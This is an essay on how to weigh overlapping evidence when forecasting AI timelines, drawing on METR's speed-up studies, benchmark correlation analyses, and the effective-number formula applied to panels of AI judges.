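Selection can also make AI look weaker than it is. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The programmers submitted tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

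This time AI cut the time taken by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. Those are speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times. But many programmers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

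METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low, and that the data were "only very weak evidence" about how much the speed-up had grown. The results should therefore get a likelihood ratio close to one. Even if AI was helping programmers a great deal, METR could have measured a small effect, because the most enthusiastic programmers would have stayed out of the study.

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as close to a lower bound and estimates that AI makes coding at AI companies about 2 times faster, according to the AI Futures Project. That estimate also draws on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they do so by a constant amount, the growth in their answers is still informative. The bias in METR's experiment is unlikely to be constant, because fewer programmers will agree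 to work without the tools as they improve. Comparing successive experiments would therefore understate how much AI had improved.

### Sinick's case for many weak arguments

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training and former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a general case for collecting weak evidence in 2013. Sinick had been trying to settle hard questions by finding one relatively strong argument, but kept changing position as new evidence came in. People whose views held up better seemed to rely on many weak, largely independent arguments.

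Sinick's example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises expected earnings. Six arguments supported it, including that graduates in such subjects earn more, that many well-paid jobs need quantitative skills, and that a hard degree signals intelligence to employers. Each argument had an obvious reply; for example, these graduates might earn more because they were more able to begin with. But if each reply has a 50% chance of defeating its argument, and the replies are independent, the chance that all six succeed is only about 1.5%. Sinick allowed for some overlap and settled on about 90% confidence in the claim.

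The 1.5% is the chance that no argument survives, not the chance that the claim is false. A surviving argument may still be weak evidence. Sinick's arguments also had to be stronger than most AI releases. Someone who starts at 60% needs a combined factor of six to reach 90%. With six independent arguments, each would have to contribute a factor of about 1.35, which is outside the range used here for weak evidence.

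Readers objected that people can easily think of weak arguments for whatever they already believe, while wishful thinking does little to help them produce a rigorous one. They also pointed out that a person surrounded by supporters of one side will hear many more arguments for it, and that a dozen studies may all come from the same four researchers. In such cases, comparing the best argument on each side may be safer than counting arguments.

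Sinick replied that the list should also include weak arguments against the claim, and that on important questions one should ask people who disagree to supply them. If the arguments still mostly support the claim, that is what one would expect if it were true. One critic was unconvinced because the number of arguments people find may depend more on what they believe than on what is true.

Sinick also suggested a better way to handle this problem, which is to ask what the world would look like if the claim were true, make four to eight independent predictions, and check them. Because the predictions can fail, skill at finding supporting arguments matters much less. This method is close to using a preset list of AI questions, and a forecaster could improve the list further by asking someone with the opposite view to write half of it.

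Sinick largely agreed with the critics about shared selection effects, and gave the example of an investor considering a start-up. The sector is growing, colleagues approve, the plan looks good and impressive people are joining, but all four could be the result of a bubble. Sinick recommended looking closely at how each argument might fail, because arguments that would all fail for the same reason provide little evidence even together.

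## Testing whether two developments are separate evidence

Sinick's investor had four encouraging signs about a start-up, and a single bubble could have produced all of them. A complete and honest list of AI developments can have the same fault. To check any two items on it, the forecaster can ask one question:

*Suppose you knew which hypothesis was true. Would hearing of the first development still change your probability for the second?*

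The forecaster should ask whether learning of one development would change the probability of the other, first supposing that the short-timeline hypothesis is true and then supposing that the long-timeline one is. If the answer is no both times, the developments are conditionally independent. Otherwise, a shared cause connects them.

### Three pairs of developments

Suppose a lab's new model sets records on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark, and both records depend on how well the training run went. Suppose also that the probability of a strong run is 0.55 if timelines are short and 0.50 if they are long. A strong run sets each record with probability 0.9, and an ordinary run does so with probability 0.2. Each record, considered alone, then has a probability of 0.585 if timelines are short and 0.55 if they are long, a ratio of about 1.06.

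If the short hypothesis is true, the science record has a probability of 58.5%. Learning about the coding record raises that to 79%, because the run was probably strong. Under the long hypothesis, the probability rises from 55% to 77%. Once we know about the coding record, the science record therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.025. Fifty more records from the same model could not raise the combined ratio above 1.1, which is the ratio we would get from knowing that the run was strong.

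The same result from two labs is a less clear case. Two rivals might announce, a month apart, models that can finish a week-long programming task. Even if we already knew whether the hypothesis was true, the first announcement would make us expect the second, since rival labs buy similar chips and use similar methods. But the second would also make it less likely that the first was a fluke or depended on a trick only one lab knew.

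METR's study of Anthropic shows that results from other labs can provide separate evidence. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. If all the labs had sped up together, adding the other labs' models would have made little difference to the estimate.

Suppose an AI system proves an open conjecture in the same month that a humanoid robot completes a factory trial. The proof should only slightly change our probability that the robot would succeed. The two systems probably learned from different data, and they can fail in different ways, because a proof only has to be right once but the robot has to pick up thousands of parts without dropping them. Both still depend on the general pace of investment, and if the same language model wrote the proof and planned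 the robot's movements, the forecaster should reassess whether the two results are separate evidence.

A development can pass the test and still be unimportant. A factory trial may be separate from everything else on the list, but it has little bearing on whether AI can automate AI research, so its ratio may be very close to one.

### Shared causes

#### The same model

Google launched Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen benchmarks on which it had the best score. Someone who entered these as nineteen developments would be counting one training run nineteen times. Later items, such as a cheaper version of the model or a coding product built on it, can also come from that run. A useful check is whether the item would have happened if the training run had failed.

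Researchers who study leaderboards have the same problem. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Many entries were adapted, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating them as separate models makes the results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the largest model families.

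#### Training methods and computing power

A new generation of chips or a better training method can improve many labs' models at once. Epoch AI has estimated how much more computing power and better software each contribute to the growth in AI capability, and found that software improvements cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year. When several labs release better models in one season, a forecaster who treats each release as separate evidence may be counting the same data centres and techniques several times.

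Forecasters can sometimes rule this cause out. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. A forecaster who had already counted data centre construction could therefore treat most of the acceleration as new information.

#### Benchmark design

Two benchmarks with different names may test nearly the same skill. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined a function-calling benchmark, which tests how well a model chooses and uses software tools. Its 20 categories fall into seven groups. Scores on the simple Python, Java and JavaScript tests had correlations of up to 0.84, where 1 means that scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they have no linear relation. In MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in 14 subjects, the correlation between subjects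 averaged 0.95, and the correlation between mathematics and physics was 0.99.

Topic labels can also hide variety. BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, has only one category but produced more varied results than any other benchmark in the study. Sha and Zhao found almost as much variety among 100 tasks that used a single software library as among tasks that used seven. Variety depended on whether different models failed on different tasks, so a forecaster can't judge the overlap between two benchmarks from their subjects alone.

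#### Rivals that copy each other

When one lab shows that a method works, others adopt it. If a rival matches a result soon after the method becomes public, the forecaster mainly learns that the method is easy to copy. That may still matter for timelines, but it is different evidence from two labs reaching the result independently.

Labs also converge without copying each other directly. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that labs train models on overlapping internet text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Sha and Zhao found that the average correlation between the tasks that different AI agents solved rose from 0.43 among early entries to 0.55 among late ones. Part of this increase may be due to the benchmark becoming too easy, since agents that solve most tasks will look alike.

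#### Several reports of one result

METR published its study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November 2026, and AP (2026) reported it the same day. Lorica and Cotra each wrote about it on 6 November. Mowshowitz followed on 9 November with *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), and Lifland and colleagues wrote about it on 10 November. Someone who follows AI closely could have seen the same finding six times in six days.

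All six articles drew on one 11-week investigation by a small team, who studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers of the public version could not check it. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. If the main estimate is too high, every article that repeats it is wrong for the same reason.

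Commentary can add arguments even when it adds no data. Cotra compared the finding with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that the company had probably crossed it. Cotra also noted that Anthropic had said in a securities filing earlier that week that it might soon cross the threshold. The filing is a separate statement by people with different incentives from METR's, but it concerns the same company's progress. It therefore deserves some weight of its own, though much less than if METR had published nothing.

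#### Forecasters who rely on each other

In her post, Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Four days later, Kokotajlo and Lifland published their own forecast, and the METR report was the largest single influence on it. In August, Kokotajlo had used Greenblatt's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, and had partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland on how fast the speed-up was growing. Earlier in the year, METR's measurement of a single model, Opus 4.6, had impressed both Cotra and Kokotajlo.

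These conversations probably improve each forecast, but they also make agreement between the forecasts less informative. If all four people shorten their timelines in the same month, the forecaster in our example should find out what changed their minds. If it was the METR report, and that report is already on the list, their four changes of mind add little evidence.

### How much benchmark results overlap

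Epoch AI has measured the overlap between more than a dozen benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. For each pair, it compared how the two benchmarks ranked the models. The median rank correlation was 0.73. For pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, it was 0.79, and for pairs in different categories, such as coding and mathematics, it was 0.68. By this measure, a mathematics record is only slightly more separate from a coding record than from another mathematics record.

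Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to models' scores on many benchmarks. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so Epoch AI interpreted it as general capability.

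The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored highly on it were good at agentic tasks, in which an AI carries out a series of actions, but weaker at vision and mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components were about as small as random data would produce. So although general capability accounted for only half the variation, much of the other half may have been noise.

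Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the large first component. A single underlying ability may improve everything at once, or labs may be working separately on each skill because customers want all of them. The scores have a shared cause in both cases, but if labs have to work on each skill separately, a set of benchmark records is weaker evidence that AI will also master tasks nobody has trained it for.

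Sha and Zhao estimated how many separate signals a set of scores provides. If the components account for shares *p₁*, *p₂* and so on of the variation, their measure is

effective dimensionality = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

For six benchmarks, this measure equals 6 if all the components have equal shares of the variation and 1 if a single component accounts for all of it. Across 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the result was about 1.7, because the first component accounted for 75.6% of the variation. Dropping MMLU-Pro changed the result by less than 0.02, while dropping IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changed it by 0.30. Sha and Zhao treat their estimates as upper limits. For BigCodeBench, the estimate was 29, but only eight or nine components could be distinguished from chance, and only two or three were reliably reproducible.

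*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result from newer data, with one factor explaining 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

Other researchers disputed in 2026 that one factor is enough. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) describes three factors: quantitative reasoning, practical common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. The researchers chose that number themselves after checking that the pattern was stable. Krakauer found that the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64% among models from late 2024 onwards, when labs began releasing models that reason at length before answering. The later group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence of a real change.

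*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) has firmer evidence, from 96 model configurations scored on 12 benchmarks. Zhu found only one factor using a standard statistical rule. But when Zhu hid the scores on one of four benchmarks of economically useful work, three factors predicted them better than a simple average of the other scores did, with a typical error of 0.433 standard deviations instead of 0.474. This advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. The simple average already explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, so the extra factors improved the predictions only modestly.

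The overlap may also be smaller among the best models, which forecasters follow most closely. When Sha and Zhao sorted the leaderboard by overall score, effective dimensionality rose from 1.4 among fairly strong models to 2.5 among the strongest, which is still less than half of six. They think the increase is because leading developers train their models in different ways.

### Why these correlations do not settle the matter

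Epoch AI's comparison includes benchmarks with models from 2019 to 2025. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 one on almost any test, which raises the correlation between tests even if they have nothing else in common.

A shared upward trend can be enough to make scores on two benchmarks strongly correlated. Suppose both scores rise by one unit a year, and each varies randomly and independently around the trend with a standard deviation of one unit. The correlation is 0.75 among models with release dates spread evenly over six years, about the same as Epoch AI's median, but zero among models released on the same day. A forecaster who already expected the yearly rise would learn nothing about one benchmark from a surprise on the other.

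Krakauer and Zhu adjusted scores for release date to try to remove the effect of time. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted them for model size to try to remove its effect.

| Study | Adjustment | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Share of first component | 90% | 77% |
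| Zhu | Release date | Share of first factor | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Much overlap remains in every case, but Krakauer's figures come from only 19 models, and Zhu's result is uncertain enough to be consistent with no fall. The choice of models can also reverse a correlation. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories and puzzles, correlated at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 within a selection of 188.

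The adjusted figures are closer to what the forecaster needs, but they still compare models with one another, while the independence test compares different ways the coming year could turn out, given the hypothesis. A chip shortage that held back every lab equally would make all the year's results disappointing, but comparing that year's models wouldn't reveal this shared cause, because they would all have lost the same amount. Correlations between models can therefore underestimate how dependent the developments are, as well as overestimate it.

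Adjusting for release date may also remove too much. The short- and long-timeline hypotheses may differ mainly in how fast capability rises. If so, some of the shared trend is an effect of whichever hypothesis is true, and that part does not count as overlap. The data cannot separate that part from the overlap, because there is only one history to study and the same hypothesis was true throughout it.

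A more direct check is whether forecast errors tend to point in the same direction. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, two of the five benchmark results were well above the median forecast, two were close to it and one was below it. If one shared cause had dominated, we would expect most of the errors to point the same way. Five benchmarks in one year are too few to measure the overlap, but a forecaster who keeps a list of questions set in advance will collect more of this evidence every year.

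### Three forecasts that agreed

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder by three methods. One extrapolated METR's time horizon, another used the speed-up AI gives programmers, and the third used the leading AI company's revenue. With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently" and became slightly more confident in the forecast.

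The speed-up method is the easiest to follow. In its simple form, Kokotajlo assumed that AI was speeding up coding by a factor of 2, that this factor minus 1 would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The factor minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The full model also allows for changes in computing power and for AI speeding up its own development.

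#### What the methods share

All three methods depend on one trend in general capability, expressed as effective compute or as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The time horizon and revenue methods estimate the capability level at which the Automated Coder arrives, and the speed-up method works out that level from how quickly coding is getting faster. The same model of computing power, research labour and software progress then determines when AI will reach that level.

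Suppose capability grows a quarter more slowly than the forecasters assumed. If we ignore AI's effect on its own development, reaching any given level would take a third longer. The simple speed-up forecast would move from 21 months to about 28, or December 2028, and the waits forecast by the other methods would grow by the same proportion. The three dates would still agree, so we cannot use their agreement to check the assumed growth rate.

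All three methods also rely on Kokotajlo's estimates of the time horizon, speed-up and revenue that would correspond to an Automated Coder, which nobody has yet seen. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland saw the output of the simple speed-up model before setting its values. Kokotajlo did not calculate the dates in advance, so he is unlikely to have made them match deliberately, but someone who expects an Automated Coder soon may still choose lower requirements for all three methods.

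Some of the data also come from the same company. The estimate of how fast coding was speeding up relied heavily on surveys of Anthropic's staff, and the revenue forecast drew on Anthropic's rapid growth. A particularly successful year at Anthropic could bring both dates forward.

#### What the methods do not share

The three measurements are quite different. METR measures how long tasks take people and tests whether models can do them, employees estimate how much faster they work with AI, and revenue is what customers pay. Errors in METR's hardest tasks would not change a company's revenue. Employees who exaggerate their productivity would not affect the time horizon, and a price rise would not affect the time horizon or the employees' estimates.

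The agreement is therefore useful evidence against a large mistake in just one of these measurements, but much weaker evidence against a mistake they all share. Suppose each method has a shared error with a standard deviation of 12 months and a separate error with a standard deviation of 6 months. One method alone would typically be wrong by about 13.4 months. The average of all three would still be wrong by about 12.5 months, compared with 7.7 if their errors were fully independent.

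Kokotajlo was right to become a little more confident, but "independently" was too strong a word. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the forecast, made the opposite adjustment. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030, and Halstead lowered this to 60%, partly to allow for unknown problems with the model.

Kokotajlo also noted that a fourth method gave a similar date. The group had estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario, which implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027. This was a further check on the forecast, but not a fully separate one, because members of the group had written the scenario and the comparison again used estimates of how much AI speeds up research.

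The surprising METR report in November then pointed to a possible error in the model that all three methods used. Lifland and colleagues began looking for faults in the model's structure and parameter values. The methods' agreement in August had not exposed the problem, because they shared that model.

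## Discounting for overlap

The three August forecasts overlapped but were not identical, as is true of most related items on a forecaster's list. Counting two overlapping items in full overstates the evidence, but dropping one discards some of it. A forecaster can find the right discount by judging the items in sequence, modelling what they have in common, or converting them into a smaller number of independent items.

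### Judging each item given the earlier ones

The exact rule is to judge each new item as if the hypothesis and all the earlier items were already known:

ratio of item *k* = P(item *k* | short, items 1 to *k*−1) / P(item *k* | long, items 1 to *k*−1)

Multiplying these ratios gives the correct update however much the items overlap. For two developments A and B, the probability of both under the short hypothesis is P(A | short) × P(B | short, A), and the long hypothesis has a matching product. Dividing the short product by the long one gives the product of the two ratios, and longer lists work the same way. For example, the coding record from one model had a ratio of 1.06, and the science record from the same model had a ratio of 1.025 given the coding record. Together they multiply the odds by about 1.09, compared with 1.13 if they were treated as independent.

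The order in which a forecaster considers the items changes their individual ratios but not the total. Suppose a lab's result has a ratio of 1.2 on its own, and a newspaper is certain to report it accurately. If the forecaster sees the result first, the article has a ratio of 1. If they read the article first, it has a ratio of 1.2 and the lab's announcement then has a ratio of 1. The forecaster can check their probabilities by scoring a pair of items in both orders. If the totals differ, some of the probabilities are inconsistent.

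This method works best for a short list, or for two or three very important items. Ten items require twenty probabilities, and to estimate the last two, the forecaster has to keep nine earlier results in mind. Few people can judge how likely a tenth release is to succeed, given long timelines and nine particular successes. The usual mistake is to judge the item on its own, which biases the total in the same direction every time. Preparing the numbers in advance is even harder, because each item needs a probability for every possible combination of earlier outcomes. Ten yes-or-no items would require 1,023 probabilities under each hypothesis.

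### Modelling the shared cause

If the forecaster can name what connects the items, they can replace all those judgements with a few numbers. Suppose the general pace of AI progress this year is either fast or slow. It is fast with probability 0.7 under the short hypothesis and 0.4 under the long one. Each development on the list succeeds with probability 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.4 if it is slow, and once we know the pace, the developments are independent.

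A single success then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68 under the short hypothesis and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56 under the long one. The ratio is 0.68 / 0.56, or about 1.21. For two successes we square the 0.8 and the 0.4, which gives 0.496 / 0.352, or about 1.41, so the second success has added a factor of only 1.16. Starting from 20%, an unbroken run of successes has these effects:

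| Successes | Ratio of the latest | True total | Forecast | Total if multiplied naively | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 23% | 1.21 | 23% |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.41 | 26% | 1.47 | 27% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.55 | 28% | 1.79 | 31% |
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.69 | 30% | 2.64 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.001 | 1.75 | 30% | 7.0 | 64% |

For two or three items, the naive method does little harm. By the tenth it has turned a modest change into a large update.

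#### Why the total has a ceiling

Let *a* be the probability of all the results on the list if progress is fast, and *b* their probability if it is slow. The total ratio is

(0.7*a* + 0.3*b*) / (0.4*a* + 0.6*b*)

We can rewrite this as a weighted average of two numbers:

1.75*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*), where *w* = 0.4*a* / (0.4*a* + 0.6*b*)

The 1.75 is the ratio for fast progress, 0.7 / 0.4, and the 0.5 is the ratio for slow progress, 0.3 / 0.6. The weight *w* is the probability that progress is fast, given the results and the long hypothesis. Since *w* lies between 0 and 1, no list of results can multiply the odds by more than 1.75 or less than 0.5.

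The results measure the pace of AI progress, so even together they cannot tell us more about the hypotheses than the pace itself would. Similarly, a hundred thermometers can establish that a patient has a fever, but their readings are no stronger evidence of flu than the fever itself. In information theory, the general form of this principle is called the data processing inequality.

Once the pace of progress is clear, a failure also has little effect. A failure at the start of the list has a ratio of 0.73, but one that follows ten successes lowers the total only from 1.75 to 1.74. This is because the forecaster is by then almost certain that progress is fast, and already expects one development in five to fail.

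Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* applies a model with the same structure to scientific experiments. A hypothesis makes some testable consequence more likely, and instruments of doubtful reliability report whether the consequence holds. In their example, the hypothesis starts at a probability of 1/2, and the consequence has a probability of 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false. The instrument has an even chance of being reliable, and if it isn't, it gives a positive report half the time. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 5/8. Further positive reports on the same consequence could never raise it above 3/4, because even certainty about the consequence would only triple the odds on the hypothesis.

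#### Where the model can go wrong

The result depends almost entirely on the 0.7 and the 0.4. If the forecaster had put the probability of fast progress under the long hypothesis at 0.5 instead of 0.4, the ceiling would be 1.4. The forecaster's time is therefore better spent on those two numbers than on the ratios of individual releases.

Two speeds may also be too few. Suppose that "fast" covers both ordinary fast progress and very fast progress. Ordinary fast progress has a probability of 0.5 under the short hypothesis and 0.35 under the long one, and very fast progress has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05. The totals are still 0.7 and 0.4, so evidence that progress is at least fast can favor the short hypothesis by a factor of at most 1.75. Evidence that progress is very fast can favor it by a factor of up to four. Ten more successes on easy tests won't distinguish very fast progress from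 ordinary fast progress, but a direct measurement like METR's study of Anthropic might.

The ceiling also applies only to evidence that bears on the hypotheses through what it shows about the pace. If researchers showed that AI could choose good research questions, that would matter for full automation even to a forecaster who already knew exactly how fast benchmark scores were rising. The forecaster should score such evidence separately, treating the pace as known.

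### The effective number

Sometimes a list contains many similar items and no obvious single cause. The forecaster can then estimate how many independent items it is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of items and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, given the hypothesis.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Suppose each item is a noisy measurement whose error has a variance of 1. The average of *n* independent measurements has a variance of 1/*n*. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the average is only as precise as an average of fewer independent measurements. If the measurements are also equally informative and normally distributed, the correct weight of evidence is the naive total divided by the same factor.

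For thirty developments with a ratio of 1.1 each, and a forecaster who starts at 20%, the results are:

| Correlation | Effective number | Combined ratio | Forecast | Limit on the effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 81% | none |
| 0.02 | 19.0 | 6.1 | 60% | 50 |
| 0.05 | 12.2 | 3.2 | 45% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 2.1 | 34% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 23% | 2 |

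The last column is 1/*r*, which the effective number approaches as the list grows. Most of the drop in the effective number happens while the correlation is still small. Thirty such developments justify a large update only if the correlation is below about 0.055, and if it is above about 0.087, no number of them is enough. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied normally distributed errors and called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low".

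#### What the formula shows about panels of AI judges

Researchers have recently applied the formula to panels of AI models that judge other models' answers. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) asked nine models from seven developers to label how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2 independent ones. The first five provided 90% of that total, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above about 2.6. On the 319 questions where all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time when they agreed.

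Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The ten were five small models, each given two styles of prompt. Three leading models from different companies had a higher correlation, 0.56, which made them worth 1.4 independent judges, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8.

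These correlations are between errors on test questions, so a forecaster can't simply reuse them for AI releases. But they show that sources with different names and owners can have a correlation far above 0.055.

#### Choosing the correlation

The correlation used to discount for overlap has to be conditional on the true hypothesis. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows why, using models that repeatedly judged whether the same responses were correct. An accurate model consistently accepts correct responses and rejects wrong ones, so its verdicts on each response match. If researchers pool the correct and incorrect responses, that matching looks like redundancy, although it comes from the model being right. The repeated verdicts of two reasoning models seemed much more correlated than those of the other models until the calculation separated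 correct responses from incorrect ones.

Epoch AI's benchmark correlations, which include years of expected progress, are unsuitable for a similar reason. In practice, nobody can measure *r* for a year's AI news. Trying several values, as in the table, is more useful because it shows whether the conclusion depends on *r*.

#### How the formula fails

Using an average correlation can understate how much independent evidence a list contains. Suppose twenty of the thirty items come from one lab and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, while the other ten are independent of everything. The average correlation over all pairs is about 0.22, which gives an effective number of 4.1 and a combined ratio of about 1.5. If the two groups are counted separately, the lab's twenty items count as 1.9 and the other ten count in full, so the effective number is 11.9 and the combined ratio is 3.1. The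 average halves the combined ratio because it spreads one lab's overlap across the whole list.

Kohli checked for this problem with a second method that does not assume equal correlations. It gave almost the same answer, although the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found cases where the pattern of correlations did matter. When they made a few judges fail together, the average correlation could fall even as the panel's majority decisions became less reliable. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula describes the variance of raw average errors only if every judge's errors have the same variance.

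Yes-or-no results cause a different error because they are not normally distributed. In the model with fast and slow progress, any two results have a correlation of about 0.155 under either hypothesis. For ten successes, the formula gives a combined ratio of about 2.2, but the true ratio is 1.75. For an endless run of successes, it gives 3.5, twice the true limit. Modeling the shared cause is better than using the formula if the forecaster knows the cause well enough to do so.

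### Grouping items by their cause

For a mixed list, a rougher procedure is often good enough:

1. Put items with the same main cause into one group, before giving any of them a ratio.
2. Describe the cause in a sentence, such as "this lab's training run went unusually well".
3. Judge how likely that is under each hypothesis, and give the whole group one ratio. If the items leave some doubt about the cause, move the ratio closer to one.
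4. Ask whether the groups still overlap, and discount again if they do.

Suppose thirty items fall into six groups, each with a ratio of 1.2. If the groups are independent, they multiply the odds by about 3.0, just short of a large update. If the general pace of progress affects them all, giving them a correlation of 0.1, the six groups count as four independent ones, and the factor falls to about 2.1. The forecast then rises to 34% instead of 43%.

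Grouping avoids the mistake in the example of the dominant lab, because twenty items from one source can no longer reduce the value of the other ten. But the forecaster still has to decide where one group ends and another begins, and a forecaster who wants a bigger update can always split a group in two. Grouping also loses detail, since two items in a group may each provide evidence that the other does not, and one ratio for both will then be too cautious unless the forecaster allows for it.

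### Evidence that is stronger together

In every case so far, overlap has reduced the value of the evidence, but it can also increase that value. This most often happens when one result rules out an explanation that would have made another result weaker evidence.

Suppose a model sets a record on a public benchmark. The model may have the ability the benchmark tests, which has a probability of 0.3 under the short hypothesis and 0.2 under the long one. The answers may also have leaked into its training data, which has a probability of 0.3 under both hypotheses, whether or not the model has the ability. Either is enough to produce the record, so the record has a probability of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51 under the short hypothesis and 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44 under the long one, a ratio of about 1.16.

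Researchers then search the training data thoroughly and establish that there was no leak. This finding alone has a ratio of exactly 1, because leaks are equally likely whichever hypothesis is true. Together, the two findings mean that the ability is real, and their combined ratio is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Given the record, the search has a ratio of about 1.29, but a forecaster who scored it separately would have dismissed it as irrelevant.

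The exact rule gives the right answer here without adjustment, but the effective-number formula cannot, because it always reduces the total when the correlation is positive. In *Dependencies in evidential reports*, Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) criticise the common habit of treating dependence as redundancy, and argue that dependent reports can sometimes be more informative than independent ones.

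Bovens and Hartmann discuss the same effect under the name "calibration". An archaeologist who has dated an object by a doubtful technique can test the technique on objects that have dates carved into them. Success makes the earlier result more credible, even though it isn't direct evidence about the first object. With the numbers from their instrument example, two successful checks would raise the probability of the hypothesis from 62.5% to 70%.

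In 2011 the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) argues that repeating the experiment with exactly the same equipment would have impressed nobody, since any systematic fault would have produced the same result. Another group, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so its results could test for a fault in OPERA's detector. Such a fault turned out to be the explanation. An AI forecaster who doubts a benchmark record should likewise value a result on new questions more than another high score on the old ones.

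### Whether varied evidence confirms more

The variety-of-evidence thesis is the idea in philosophy that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence. It is the reason for preferring ten results from ten sources to ten from one. Bovens and Hartmann showed that the thesis has exceptions.

Their argument depends on how unreliable sources behave. Take an instrument that has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it always reports correctly whether the hypothesis is true. If it is unreliable, it has a 10% chance of giving a positive report regardless. One positive report has a ratio of 3.5. The value of a second depends on where it comes from:

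| Second positive report | Behaviour of an unreliable instrument | Combined ratio | Forecast from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a separate instrument | Random or fixed | 12.25 | 75% |
| From the same instrument | Answers at random each time | 26 | 87% |
| From the same instrument | Always gives the same answer | 3.5 | 47% |

If an unreliable instrument answers at random, it has a 1% chance of giving two positive reports. Two positive reports are therefore a good sign that the instrument works, in which case both can be trusted. Let *r* now be the chance that an instrument is reliable, and *a* the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive report. In this simple model, two positive reports from one instrument are stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments whenever (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is more than 0.5.

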